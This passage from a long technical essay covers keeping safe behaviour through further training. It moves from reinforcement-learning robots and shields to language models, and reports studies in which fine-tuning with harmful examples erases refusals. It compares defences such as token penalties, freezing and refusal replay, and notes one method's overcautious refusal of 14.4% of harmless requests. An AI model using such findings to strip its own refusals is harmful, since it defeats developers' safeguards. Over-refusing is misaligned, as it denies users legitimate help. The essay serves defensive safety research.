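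The copy also learns only from what the acting robot does. In a neural network, this can leave its estimate of an avoided action wrong even if the robot sometimes tries that action. *Self-Confirming Superposition Traps in Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which an agent chooses between two branches, S and E. After either choice, the agent must reproduce two of three numbers, but its internal code can keep only two of the three apart. S never requires the first two numbers together, so an agent that mostly chooses S fits its data best by merging them. E requires them together half the time. With the merged code, E returns −0.5 and S returns 0, so the agent avoids E. If the agent chose E and refitted its code, E would return 0.5.

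Choosing E occasionally doesn't fix this. The best code stays exactly the same until E makes up about 38% of the agent's choices, and an agent that starts below that share ends up never choosing E. In the low-value loop described earlier, the agent lacked data about the avoided action. Here it has the data, but they carry too little weight in training to change the fit.

Shi and colleagues then trained neural networks on the task with PPO, keeping both branches in the training data. Of 100 runs that began by preferring S, four ended up preferring E. All 100 runs that began by preferring E continued to do so and earned more reward. When the network had ample capacity, every run ended up preferring E, whichever branch it preferred at first.

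They also prove a condition under which replaying old data prevents the trap. In its simplest form, the better action's share of the training weight must exceed

(error that sharing one network makes unavoidable + remaining fitting error) / advantage of the better action

If the two errors add up to 0.1 and the advantage is 0.5, a share above 20% is enough. An action the robot tries on one visit in twenty has a share of only 5%, so the designer should oversample those crossings when training the copy.

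Another remedy is to start some training episodes in the neglected states. In a four-stage version of the task, this improved the final return in all 20 pairs of runs with a small network. In DoorKey, where the agent must fetch a key and open a door, it improved success in 11 of 12 comparisons. None of these tasks measured safety. For a state like B, the extra episodes should be run in a simulator.

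### Simulators and changes in dynamics

A simulator lets the designer test both roads without risking an accident, but it contains only the changes that someone has put into it. If nobody has added the rockfall, the simulated detour is still open. A simulator is more useful for checking a proposed new value after the log shows a change. Even then, simulation alone doesn't establish that the real machine is safe, as Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Who Improves the Robot?*, a survey of self-improving robots.

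The designer can also monitor the environment by having a model predict the next state and the program compare that prediction with what happens. *Fear Field* (Odriozola-Olalde, Arana-Arexolaleiba and colleagues, 2023) used such a comparison to tighten and relax a shield. Its robot crossed a frozen lake of 100 squares, 16 of them holes. The robot normally moved one square at a time, but for part of each trial the ice became slippery and every move carried it an extra square.

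If the robot now slides two squares per move but the shield's model still predicts one, the shield lets it slide into a hole two squares away. Fear Field measures the gap between the predicted and actual positions, here one square, and closes every square within that distance of a hole. The outdated prediction now places the robot on a closed square, so the shield blocks the move. Meanwhile, the program collects 1,000 samples and retrains the model. It reopens the squares only after the predicted positions have matched the actual ones for 800 steps in a row.

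Over 50 trials, the robot reached unsafe states at the following rates:

| Method | Unsafe states |
|---|---|
| Q-learning alone | 0.77% |
| With a shield | 0.0156% |
| With a shield and Fear Field | 0.00179% |

In 60% of the trials, the robot with Fear Field never reached an unsafe state. But it took longer to find a new path to the goal, and in two trials it never settled on one after the ice returned to normal. The model had not updated properly and the robot kept moving into danger, so it never collected the data that would have corrected the model.

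The release condition also depends on an environment without randomness, and Odriozola-Olalde and colleagues leave random environments to future work. If chance changed the outcome of one move in a hundred, a run of 800 matching steps would have a probability of about 0.03%, and the extra squares would almost never reopen. A designer would have to compare error rates instead of requiring every step to match.

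Fear Field reacts after the first surprise, while the method in Tomashevskiy's *Adjustment Speed as a Safety Constraint for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tries to act earlier. A network summarises recent experience as a point in an abstract space and forecasts where that point will be ten updates later. The distance between the current point and the forecast point measures the coming change. If this distance exceeds a recovery threshold, the program lowers the level of risk at which a shield rejects an action. The program sets the threshold from earlier changes after which the agent returned to an acceptable rate of violations in time.

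In a simulated motorway merge, this reduced the share of steps with a safety violation. The table averages ten runs of each method:

| Method | First 1,000 steps after a change | 3,000 to 5,000 steps after a change | Worst 1,000-step period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DQN | 0.069 | 0.070 | 0.084 |
| Forecast used to penalise risky actions | 0.056 | 0.060 | 0.042 |
| Forecast used to tighten a shield | 0.051 | 0.031 | 0.034 |
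| Both | 0.044 | 0.040 | 0.054 |

These results are weak evidence that forecasting change helps. The traffic changed every two steps on average, so the first 1,000 steps after one change contained about 500 others. That would explain why the ordinary agent did equally badly in the first two columns. The comparison also lacks a shield with a fixed risk limit, so the improvement may come from shielding alone. Tomashevskiy reports no full analysis of task performance, so it is unclear how much the caution reduced driving ability. A forecaster trained on traffic patterns also cannot predict events such as a rockfall.

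### Avoidance that outlasts the danger

Animals and people face the same difficulty as a robot that no longer crosses the shortcut. Moutoussis, Shahar and colleagues (2018), in *Computation in Psychotherapy*, describe an experiment in which rodents received a shock about ten seconds after a light came on. The experimenters then switched off the shocks and, at the same time, let the animals escape over a barrier. Over the next 20 trials the animals jumped sooner and sooner. It took about 270 trials before they stayed past the moment when the shock used to come.

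A model with bootstrapped values reproduces this. The animal escapes early and rarely reaches the later states, so they keep their negative values. These values fade only because the animal is sometimes slow to jump and finds that nothing happens. Freezing the values would prevent even this gradual correction.

Exposure with response prevention treats this kind of avoidance in people by having the patient enter the feared situation without using their usual protective behaviour. In the model, this didn't have to remove the negative values completely, only reduce them until the agent began to learn from its own choices again. For the robot, unfreezing the shortcut's −1 may change nothing by itself, because a greedy robot still won't cross unless the designer makes it.

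*A dimensional measure of safety behavior* (Wong and Pittig, 2021) found a similar effect in people. Participants saw a shape that had previously come with an electric shock and chose how strongly to avoid the shock, from 0 to 100%. The researchers then stopped the shocks without telling them. In the first of two experiments, each with 100 participants, those who avoided more at the end of this safe phase expected a shock more strongly when avoidance was no longer possible. A reward of up to four cents for not avoiding led people to avoid less and learn more during the safe phase. But the paid and unpaid groups did not differ significantly in how far their expectation of a shock rebounded in the final test.

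One proposed remedy ties caution to uncertainty. *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making* (Mahajan, Tong and colleagues, 2025) combines ordinary learned values with a separate fear of punishment. The weight on fear is proportional to a running average of the absolute prediction errors, up to a maximum of 1. In a simulated grid with painful squares, a fixed weight of 0.5 was safer than 0.1 but slowed learning, and 0.9 did badly on both safety and speed. The flexible weight was almost as safe as 0.5 and reached the goal in far fewer steps. The flexible model also captured the choices and reaction times of 28 people in a virtual-reality task.

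This rule would need two changes at B. First, the program should take the errors from the learning copy, where they shrink towards zero, because the frozen value of −1 gives an error of 11 on every crossing of the repaired road and the weight would never fall. Second, the program should treat low uncertainty only as a reason to test the shortcut, and release the frozen value only if the test results support it, because the copy's errors also shrink to zero on a road that always gives a penalty of 100.

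### Rules for releasing a value

The release rule sets the condition under which a frozen value may change again. This table compares the main options when the designer has frozen both roads at B:

| Release rule | If a crew repairs the shortcut | If the detour collapses |
|---|---|---|
| Never release | The robot loses 2 on every visit | It has an accident on every visit |
| Retest after 1,000 visits | It loses up to 2,000 before the retest | It has up to 1,000 accidents before the retest |
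| Human review after an alarm | It switches roads once a person confirms the repair | It has accidents until the person responds |
| Allow only reductions in value | It loses 2 on every visit | It stops using the detour after one accident |
| Raise a value after 299 safe test crossings | It switches roads after the test | The rule does not apply |

Putting an expiry date on a blocked value catches slow changes that don't set off an alarm. When the date arrives, the agent should test the value rather than resume ordinary learning, because a few lucky crossings could mislead the agent again.

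Human review is slow, but a person can get evidence that the robot doesn't have, for example by calling the road crew. Zhou and colleagues recommend checking old safety labels against the current dynamics and sensors, and logging proposed and executed actions separately. They also warn against raising alarm thresholds just to reduce the number of interventions. Restoring an earlier copy of the policy, the usual remedy for a bad update, can't correct for a change in the road.

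Allowing only reductions lets the robot respond quickly to danger, and a false alarm at these junctions loses little. If one freak accident lowers the value of a detour that is still sound, the robot takes the exit at A and loses 2.2 per trip until someone restores the value, whereas ignoring a real collapse loses 95 per trip. But A's estimate doesn't change immediately after the accident, so the robot returns to B once more, where it now prefers the shortcut. The program should therefore make the robot stop and wait when the value of a protected safe action collapses, instead of letting it take the next best road.

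Raising the value of an unsafe action needs much stronger evidence. Suppose the designer will release the shortcut only with 95% confidence that its accident rate is below 1%. If the rate were exactly 1%, the probability of n crossings without an accident would be 0.99ⁿ. The designer needs the smallest n for which this is at most 0.05:

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 ≈ 298.1

The test therefore takes 299 crossings, all without an accident. A limit of 1% suits this junction because the shortcut is worth more than the detour if fewer than 1.8% of trips on it involve an accident. A limit of 0.1% would take 2,995 crossings.

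If the crew hasn't repaired the road, the test ends at the first accident, after ten crossings on average, and loses about 90 in reward compared with taking the detour each time. If the road has been repaired, it earns 2 more per visit than the detour, which adds up to 90 in 45 visits. The test is worthwhile in terms of reward, but if an accident could injure someone, the designer should inspect the road first and do as much of the testing as possible with an empty robot.

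The test often fails a road that is safe enough. If the accident rate is 0.5%, half the limit, the robot has only a 22% chance of completing 299 crossings without an accident. Allowing one accident raises the required number of crossings to 473. The designer has to choose between these versions beforehand, since extending a test after it has failed makes a wrong release more likely. The crossings must also cover the conditions the robot will meet later, because a test in dry weather doesn't show that the road is safe when it is icy.

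### Leaving a trusted policy only where data suffice

Some learning algorithms apply an evidence threshold automatically. The algorithm in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) starts with a trusted policy, called the baseline, and a fixed set of recorded experience. It counts how often each action appears in each state. If the count is below a threshold N, the new policy must take that action with the same probability as the baseline. The algorithm gives the remaining probability to the well-sampled action with the highest estimated value. "Bootstrapping" here means falling back on the baseline, not updating one estimate from another.

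Suppose the baseline takes the detour on 95% of visits to B and the shortcut on 5%, and the record contains 100 visits, five of them by the shortcut. There is a 59% chance that all five went well. In that case, an ordinary learner would estimate the shortcut's value at 10 and switch to it completely. With N = 10, the new policy still takes the shortcut on only 5% of visits.

The algorithm also keeps the shortcut at 5% if one of the five crossings ended in an accident. A variant relaxes this rule only in the cautious direction, letting the new policy take a poorly sampled action less often than the baseline but never more often. Here the five rewards average −12, so the variant drops the shortcut altogether. *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019) reports a safety proof only for the original, but better empirical results for the variant.

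Laroche and colleagues tested both versions 100,000 times in a grid of 25 squares, with new data each time. Ordinary learning from the record improved on the baseline on average, but some runs produced disastrous policies because the program had seen some actions only once or twice. The variant stayed above the baseline even in the worst 1% of runs. In a helicopter simulation with 300 runs, an ordinary DQN did worse than the baseline on average. A DQN with the threshold beat the baseline on average and, when N was at least 8, in the worst tenth of runs too.

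The theoretical guarantee requires much larger counts. An ordinary learner that ignores the baseline comes within ζ of the best possible return, with probability 1 − δ, if every action in every state has at least this many samples:

N = 8V² / (ζ²(1 − γ)²) × ln(2·S·A·2^S / δ)

S is the number of states, A the number of actions and V the largest possible return. For the 25-square grid with four actions, γ = 0.95, V = 1, ζ = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this comes to about 8.2 million samples. Baseline bootstrapping applies the threshold only to the actions whose probabilities it changes, but a similarly strong guarantee still requires counts of that order of magnitude. The experiments used thresholds such as 10 and 20.

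Thresholds that low are risky when accidents are rare but severe. With N = 10, there is a 35% chance that ten recorded crossings of the shortcut include no accidents, in which case the algorithm would switch to the shortcut. For a dangerous action, the designer should set N based on the acceptable accident rate, as in the 299-crossing test.

The method also assumes that the baseline is safe. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) relaxes that assumption. Its method uses the record to calculate a range for the probability of each transition, then finds the worst-case chance that an action leads to an unsafe state before the agent reaches its target. A shield removes actions above a risk limit from both the new policy and the baseline. The designer has to know which states are unsafe and which transitions are possible,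 but not how likely those transitions are.

The experiments covered four benchmarks, with 1,000 runs of the method on each. The shield helped most when there was little data. In a maze with two ghosts and about 118,000 states, the worst 1% of shielded runs did better than the average unshielded run. On a frozen lake, small datasets led to policies that avoided the holes but never reached the goal.

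Galesloot and colleagues' ranges are wide because they come from Hoeffding's inequality, a simple bound that holds for any probability. At 95% confidence for a single transition, 299 samples leave a margin of about 8 percentage points either way, and narrowing it to 1 point takes about 18,400 samples. They note that other statistical methods may give tighter ranges.

All these counts are valid only if the environment has stayed the same. Suppose the record contains 10,000 trips by the detour from before the collapse. Each new accident barely changes the average, and the road to B looks worse than the exit at A only after 232 accidents. When a detector reports a change, the program should therefore set the older data aside and restart the count. But when the count is zero, baseline bootstrapping copies the trusted policy, which takes the detour at B. The designer also has to withdraw the baseline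 at B and send the robot out by the other exit at A until someone has inspected the road.

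## Applying the idea to language models

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The state is the text so far, an action is the next token, and the policy is the probability the model gives to each possible token. There is usually no table of state values to freeze, and nobody can list the dangerous states, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens already allows 10¹⁵ texts of three tokens. Most safety studies test whether the model refuses harmful requests, and the parameters that produce a refusal also produce everything else the model writes.

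Developers fine-tune (further train) a finished model in two main ways. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to copy answers it is given. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and a reward makes them more or less likely. Most research on preserving safety uses supervised fine-tuning, so its results apply to reinforcement learning only by analogy. The usual measure of safety is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer.

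### Rewards for correct answers

Cho, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, studied reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer to a maths or coding problem is correct. Training maximises

average reward − β D_KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where π_ref is the starting model and β sets the penalty for moving away from it. The best policy for this objective takes the starting probability of each way of answering, r, multiplies it by w(r) = exp(g(r)/β), and rescales the results to add up to 1. Here g(r) is the chance that r earns the reward. If s(r) is the chance that r is safe, then

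change in safety ≤ |Cov(s, w)| / E[w]

with the covariance and the average taken under the starting model. If safety and success are independent, the covariance is zero and safety doesn't change.

The penalty itself gives little protection. Suppose a model complies with a harmful request one time in a million, and the reward is 1 for complying and 0 for refusing. With β = 1, the best policy complies only about three times in a million. With β = 0.1 it complies 2% of the time, and with β = 0.05, 99.8%. Cho and colleagues list β as 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for their 32-billion-parameter model. Real training stops short of the best policy, but with a β this small, refusals survive mainly because training on maths doesn't reward unsafe answers.

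The formula also adjusts the answers to each prompt separately, as if they were entries in a table. In a network, training on maths can shift the answers to harmful requests, just as the robot's training at N shifted its estimate at B, and the bound doesn't cover this effect.

Cho and colleagues therefore also measured safety, using 1,418 harmful prompts from five collections. Pooling their results gives these rates of harmful answers:

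| Starting model | Training | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths | 26.0% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths (GRPO) | 59.8% | 51.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Reinforcement learning, maths (REINFORCE++) | 59.8% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, code | 14.5% | 15.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 14.5% | 16.9% |
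| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reinforcement learning, maths | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, OpenThinker | 9.8% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised, s1.1 | 9.8% | 44.1% |

On average, reinforcement learning lowered the rate by 3.2 percentage points, and Cho and colleagues conclude that it maintains safety. But the rate fell only for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which had little safe behaviour to lose, and rose by 1 to 4 points in the other four runs. It rose much more for the supervised models, by 15 and 34 points, but other research groups trained those on different data, which may explain part of the difference.

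Refusals are also only one kind of safe behaviour. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (Kini, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from. For models trained with reinforcement learning, the average toxicity score rose from 17.7% to 31.4%, and from 13.5% to 20.9% when the instructions forbade toxic content. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning did worse, scoring about 41% with or without that instruction. The paper's most dramatic result, a fall in the safety score from 80% to 20%, came from models distilled from a stronger model, not from those trained with reinforcement learning.

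Reinforcement learning does less damage to a model's earlier abilities than supervised fine-tuning, probably because it mostly reweights answers the model already gives, whereas supervised examples can pull the model towards text it would never have written. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that, at equal performance on a new task, models trained with reinforcement learning kept more of their earlier abilities. Forgetting depended on how far the model had moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence on the new task. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) also found more forgetting with supervised fine-tuning.

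### Forgetting within a single run

Reinforcement learning can still erase what a model learned earlier in the same run. Shen and colleagues trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on logic puzzles, maths and coding. They measured reasoning ability, not safety. Their algorithm was a version of GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt and gives each answer an advantage:

advantage = its reward − the group's average reward

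Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If every answer sampled for a prompt is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. If the model samples eight answers and its success rate falls from 10% to 0.1%, the chance of getting at least one correct answer falls from 57% to 0.8%, so the model has almost no opportunity to relearn what it has lost.

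The order of training examples contributes to the problem. Shen and colleagues saved successful answers from reinforcement-learning runs and used them for supervised fine-tuning, either in their original order or shuffled. With a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on coding, the unrecovered loss (the average drop from each problem's best success rate) was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled.

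One remedy for forgetting in reinforcement learning is to store correct answers and keep training the model to reproduce them, favouring prompts on which it has recently done badly. This replay reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of eight settings. For Qwen3-8B on maths, the unrecovered loss fell from 17.5 to 4.5 points and final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. In the eighth setting, number puzzles in which letters stand for digits, ordinary training stalled within about 150 steps, so the model had little to forget. Replay raised final accuracy there from 31.8% to 58.6%.

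A KL penalty was less reliable than replay, partly because it protects only what the starting model could already do. This limit matters less for refusals, because the starting model can usually refuse already. But the penalty also did not stop some runs from collapsing at high learning rates, whereas replay kept them stable.

Replaying refusals is worth trying, though nobody in this study did it. If a model refuses a harmful request eight times out of eight, every refusal gets the same reward and the advantages are zero. Adding harmful requests to the training prompts therefore doesn't reinforce refusals until the model starts complying with some of them. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) identifies this loss of signal, which it calls advantage collapse, as one of two ways safety training with GRPO fails. A replay term avoids the problem because it doesn't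 depend on differences in reward within a group.

### Holding a few tokens in place

The closest language-model counterpart to freezing particular actions is PACT, a method for supervised fine-tuning that Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*. To find the tokens to protect, they compared Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with its pre-trained version on safe answers to harmful questions, and chose the 50 tokens whose probability was highest relative to the pre-trained version. The top ten include "I", "cannot" and "provide".

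These tokens affect safety. In the pre-trained version, raising their scores cut the attack success rate from 33.5% to 0.5%, and banning them raised it to 41.5%. The same changes to random tokens moved the rate by at most 1.5 percentage points.

During fine-tuning, PACT penalises the model when its probabilities for these 50 tokens differ from those of a frozen copy. It can make this penalty heavy while leaving other tokens almost free to change. If the same penalty applied to every token, harmful training examples could still lower the probability of "cannot" when the penalty was weak, and a strong penalty would also hold back the words and numbers that must change for the new task.

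Wang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time while training on a news-classification task, AG News, with 10% harmful examples:

| Penalty | Attack success on HarmBench | Task accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Same penalty on all tokens | 73.0% | 89.3% |
| Only on the 50 safety tokens | 69.0% | 88.5% |
| Stronger on the most important of them | 51.5% | 89.2% |
| With a corrected reference | 10.5% | 88.7% |
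| With the correction fading later in the answer | 13.5% | 89.1% |

Choosing the tokens lowered the attack success rate by only 4 points, while correcting the reference lowered it by 41. The frozen copy is less likely to refuse when its context includes part of a harmful training answer, so it is a poor reference when a good one matters most. PACT corrects this by mixing in the predictions the copy makes without the user's request.

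Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct started with an attack success rate of 7%. Ordinary fine-tuning on 4,500 grade-school maths problems (GSM8K) and 500 harmful examples raised it to 94.5%. With PACT, the rate rose to 29.5%, and maths accuracy was only 0.8 points lower. PACT's benefit was much smaller when the training data contained no harmful examples. On AG News without them, ordinary fine-tuning raised the rate from 7% to just 8%, while PACT lowered it to 6% but reduced accuracy by 2.3 points.

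### Skipping examples and trimming gradients

Discarding samples from B didn't protect the robot, because the damage came from training at N. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) instead discard the ordinary training examples that do the most harm, in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*. They found that examples with large gradients, which change the parameters most, caused the greatest loss of safety. Many of these were short-answer questions, which require a model that usually writes long replies to change its style.

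Their filter keeps the 20% of examples in each batch whose gradients are closest to the median size. They used supervised fine-tuning on four harmless tasks in turn and averaged the attack success rate across the stages. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 36.7% with ordinary training and 10.2% with the filter. Choosing examples at random gave 31.1%, a uniform KL penalty 33.5%, and limiting the size of every gradient 31.2%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the filter reduced the rate from 44.2% to 18.3%. The filter required 51% more computation.

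A filter like this can also discard the most informative examples. The robot's first update at N had an error of 10 because the estimate there was wrong. If a filter had skipped every large error at N, the robot would have stayed safe at B without learning that N's shortcut was valuable.

Gradient projection keeps the training example but removes the part of its update that conflicts with safety. *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2025) uses the projection that Josifovski and colleagues applied to their robot arm, but projects only the task gradient and then adds a multiple of the safety gradient.

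*NeuronGuard* (2026) reports that the safety gradient and the task gradient conflict in a large fraction of supervised fine-tuning steps. To avoid favouring either goal, its method picks one of the two at random and removes only the part of it that conflicts with the other. When it picks the safety gradient, the task gradient keeps the part that works against safety. Always picking the task gradient would give safety priority.

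### Freezing neurons and layers

Freezing the parts of a network that seem responsible for refusals is the most literal form of update blocking, and it has generally failed. The experiments described here all used supervised fine-tuning. *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024) froze the neurons most important for safety and found that this worked only with ten training examples and more than half of those neurons frozen. Freezing may fail because fine-tuning creates new routes around the frozen neurons.

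Freezing whole layers has a similar weakness. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) tested layer freezing on six models. Freezing helped in four when there were few harmful training examples, but with a hundred, refusals almost disappeared in all six. The damage had moved to unfrozen layers. Fine-tuning disrupted refusals even though the models' internal activity still separated harmful requests from harmless ones.

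In *Rethinking LLM Fine-Tuning via Weight Space Reparameterization*, Kim, Won and colleagues (2026) varied how much of a safety-tuned Llama-2-7B they froze during fine-tuning. The average attack success rate was 53.8% with nothing frozen, 34.0% with 10% of the parameters frozen, and 18.4% with half frozen. They also tested SN-Tune, an existing method that freezes safety neurons, on six chat models, and it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on all six. For Llama-3.1-8B, the attack success rate was 54.4% with SN-Tune and 9.3% with ordinary fine-tuning.

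The two junctions show how freezing a weight can fail to protect the behaviour it was meant to protect. Only w₂ is specific to B, but freezing it would change nothing, because training at N raises B's estimated value through w₁. That value depends on the sum w₁ + w₂. If the designer freezes the sum at −1 and lets the difference w₁ − w₂ change, the robot can reach the exact solution, (12, −13).

Kim and colleagues' own method, WSR-Tune, looks for combinations like this in a large network:

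1. Run the model on harmful requests with safe refusals and record the inputs to each layer.
2. Find the main directions in which these inputs vary, and rewrite the layer's weights as coefficients along those directions.
3. Freeze the 10% of coefficients to which the safety loss is most sensitive, and fine-tune the others.

For the two junctions, B's features are (1, 1), so the first direction would be the sum of the weights. On Llama-2-7B-Chat fine-tuned on maths, WSR-Tune lowered the attack success rate from 20.8% to 6.9% but also lowered accuracy from 41.2% to 39.0%. Most of the safety gain didn't depend on the new directions, because choosing important parameters in the same way but freezing them in their original form gave an attack success rate of 9.2% and an accuracy of 40.4%.

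*Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites further evidence that freezing the regions linked to safety is not enough. This is consistent with the robot example, where the designer had to protect B's output rather than the weight that seemed most closely tied to it.

### Rehearsing refusals

Rehearsal protects the output directly. In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) compared it with other methods in supervised fine-tuning. They first trained Llama-2-7B to refuse harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on maths problems. Dark Experience Replay (DER) performed best overall. It stores harmful requests with the raw scores the safe model gave each possible token, and penalises the squared difference between those scores and the current model's. In this experiment it stored 250 examples, or 5% of the maths data.

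| Method | Attack success, harmless data | Attack success, 10% harmful data | Maths accuracy, 10% harmful data | Harmless requests refused, 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0% | 76.7% | 22.4% | 1.3% |
| EWC | 44.8% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 16.6% | 20.6% | Not tested |
| Learning without Forgetting | 2.7% | 2.7% | 20.4% | 3.0% |
| Lisa | 0% | 1.8% | 20.0% | 18.0% |
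| DER | 0.5% | 2.3% | 20.8% | 14.4% |

A-GEM uses gradient projection and calculates the safety gradient from stored examples. It worked almost as well as DER on harmless data but much worse when some of the data was harmful. One likely reason is that it removes only the conflict with the average gradient of its stored examples, so other refusals can still weaken. It also doesn't correct the model after safe behaviour has weakened, whereas DER's penalty grows as the model drifts.

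Learning without Forgetting keeps the model's internal representations of the new task's data close to the safe model's. It stores no safety examples, which probably explains why it refused fewer harmless requests and why it failed when 20% of the data was harmful. Its attack success rate then rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for DER. Lisa alternates between safety data and task data. It was slightly safer than DER on Llama-2-7B, but its results varied more between models. On Mistral-7B, its attack success rate was 19.5%, compared with 7.1% for DER. On Gemma-2B, its attack success rate was lower than DER's (0.6% against 4.0%), but so was its maths accuracy (21.0% against 32.6%).

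DER's main drawback was excessive caution, as it refused 14.4% of harmless requests that looked harmful. The designer should therefore also store some requests of this kind with helpful answers, much as the robot needs to rehearse harmless junctions that resemble B.

Harmless data did far more damage here than in the PACT experiments. Both the tasks and the starting models were different. Alssum and colleagues had used only 10,000 examples to teach their models to refuse, while Wang and colleagues started from finished commercial models, whose refusals may have been harder to overwrite.

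### Exploration and refusals

Language models usually explore by sampling from their own probabilities, not by choosing a random token with probability ε. A temperature setting controls how varied the samples are. At temperature T, the program raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to sum to 1. If a model complies with a harmful request one time in 1,000 at temperature 1, and the choice depends on a single token, a temperature of 1.5 makes it comply about one time in 100. In a group of eight answers, the chance of at least one unsafe answer rises from 0.8% to 7.7%.

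What the model learns from that answer depends on the reward. Suppose the other seven answers are refusals:

| How the program scores the group | Advantage of the unsafe answer | Advantage of each refusal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 for complying, 0 for refusing | +7/8 | −1/8 |
| 0 for complying, 1 for refusing | −7/8 | +1/8 |
| It discards the unsafe answer | None | 0 |

In the first case, the unsafe answer is like a lucky crossing of the shortcut, and further exploration can gradually erase the refusal. In the second, the same exploration strengthens the refusal. In the third, the model learns nothing about refusing.

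None of this happens if the training prompts contain no harmful requests. A model training only on maths never samples its refusals, so they are like a state the robot no longer visits. Exploration can't overwrite them directly, but training on maths can still overwrite them by changing shared parameters.

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model new actions that its safety training didn't cover. Yang, Padarha and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Search Misaligns Instruction-Tuning*, trained Qwen and Llama models to answer harmless questions with a search engine. After training, the Qwen model still scored 92.5 out of 100 for refusing harmful requests, compared with 91.8 before. But in adversarial tests of the search step, the models' queries scored up to 69.6% lower on safety than the original models' queries, even though the training objective included a KL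 penalty. Training rewarded queries that closely matched the question, whether or not the question was harmful.

Yang and colleagues penalised search queries whose internal representations moved towards those of harmful searches. This restored the original level of search safety within 200 training steps, without reducing accuracy on ordinary questions. A designer who protects refusals therefore also needs to test every new kind of action, such as searching or running code.

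Some reinforcement-learning methods already restrict updates token by token, but to improve reasoning rather than safety. They use entropy to measure how uncertain the model is about each token. *ERR+* (2026) cites a finding by a different Wang and colleagues (2025) that training on only the 20% most uncertain tokens worked at least as well as training on all of them. *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) keeps the more certain tokens close to the original model and lets the uncertain ones change more freely. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Semantic and Token Entropy for LLM Reasoning* (2025) also constrains the certain tokens, because skipping their updates altogether can make training unstable.

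A gate based on uncertainty would protect refusals poorly. If a model refuses with 99.9% probability and otherwise complies, the entropy is 0.008, so the gate would block updates to the refusal. If training elsewhere lowers that probability to 50%, the entropy rises to 0.69 and the gate allows updates just when the refusal most needs protection. *Ignore the KL Penalty!* (2025) weakens the KL penalty on critical tokens to encourage exploration. This helped GPT-2, a small early language model, with arithmetic, but could be dangerous if the critical token were the first word of a refusal. The designer should instead set the gate using a fixed safe copy of the model and a separate label for harmful requests.

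None of these studies varied exploration and the protection of refusals together. A direct test would start with a model that refuses reliably and train it with reinforcement learning at several temperatures, with and without replayed refusals. Only some runs would include harmful requests among the training prompts. Testing saved copies of the model on separate harmful requests, at one fixed temperature and with learning off, would then distinguish lasting damage from unsafe answers caused only by more varied sampling.
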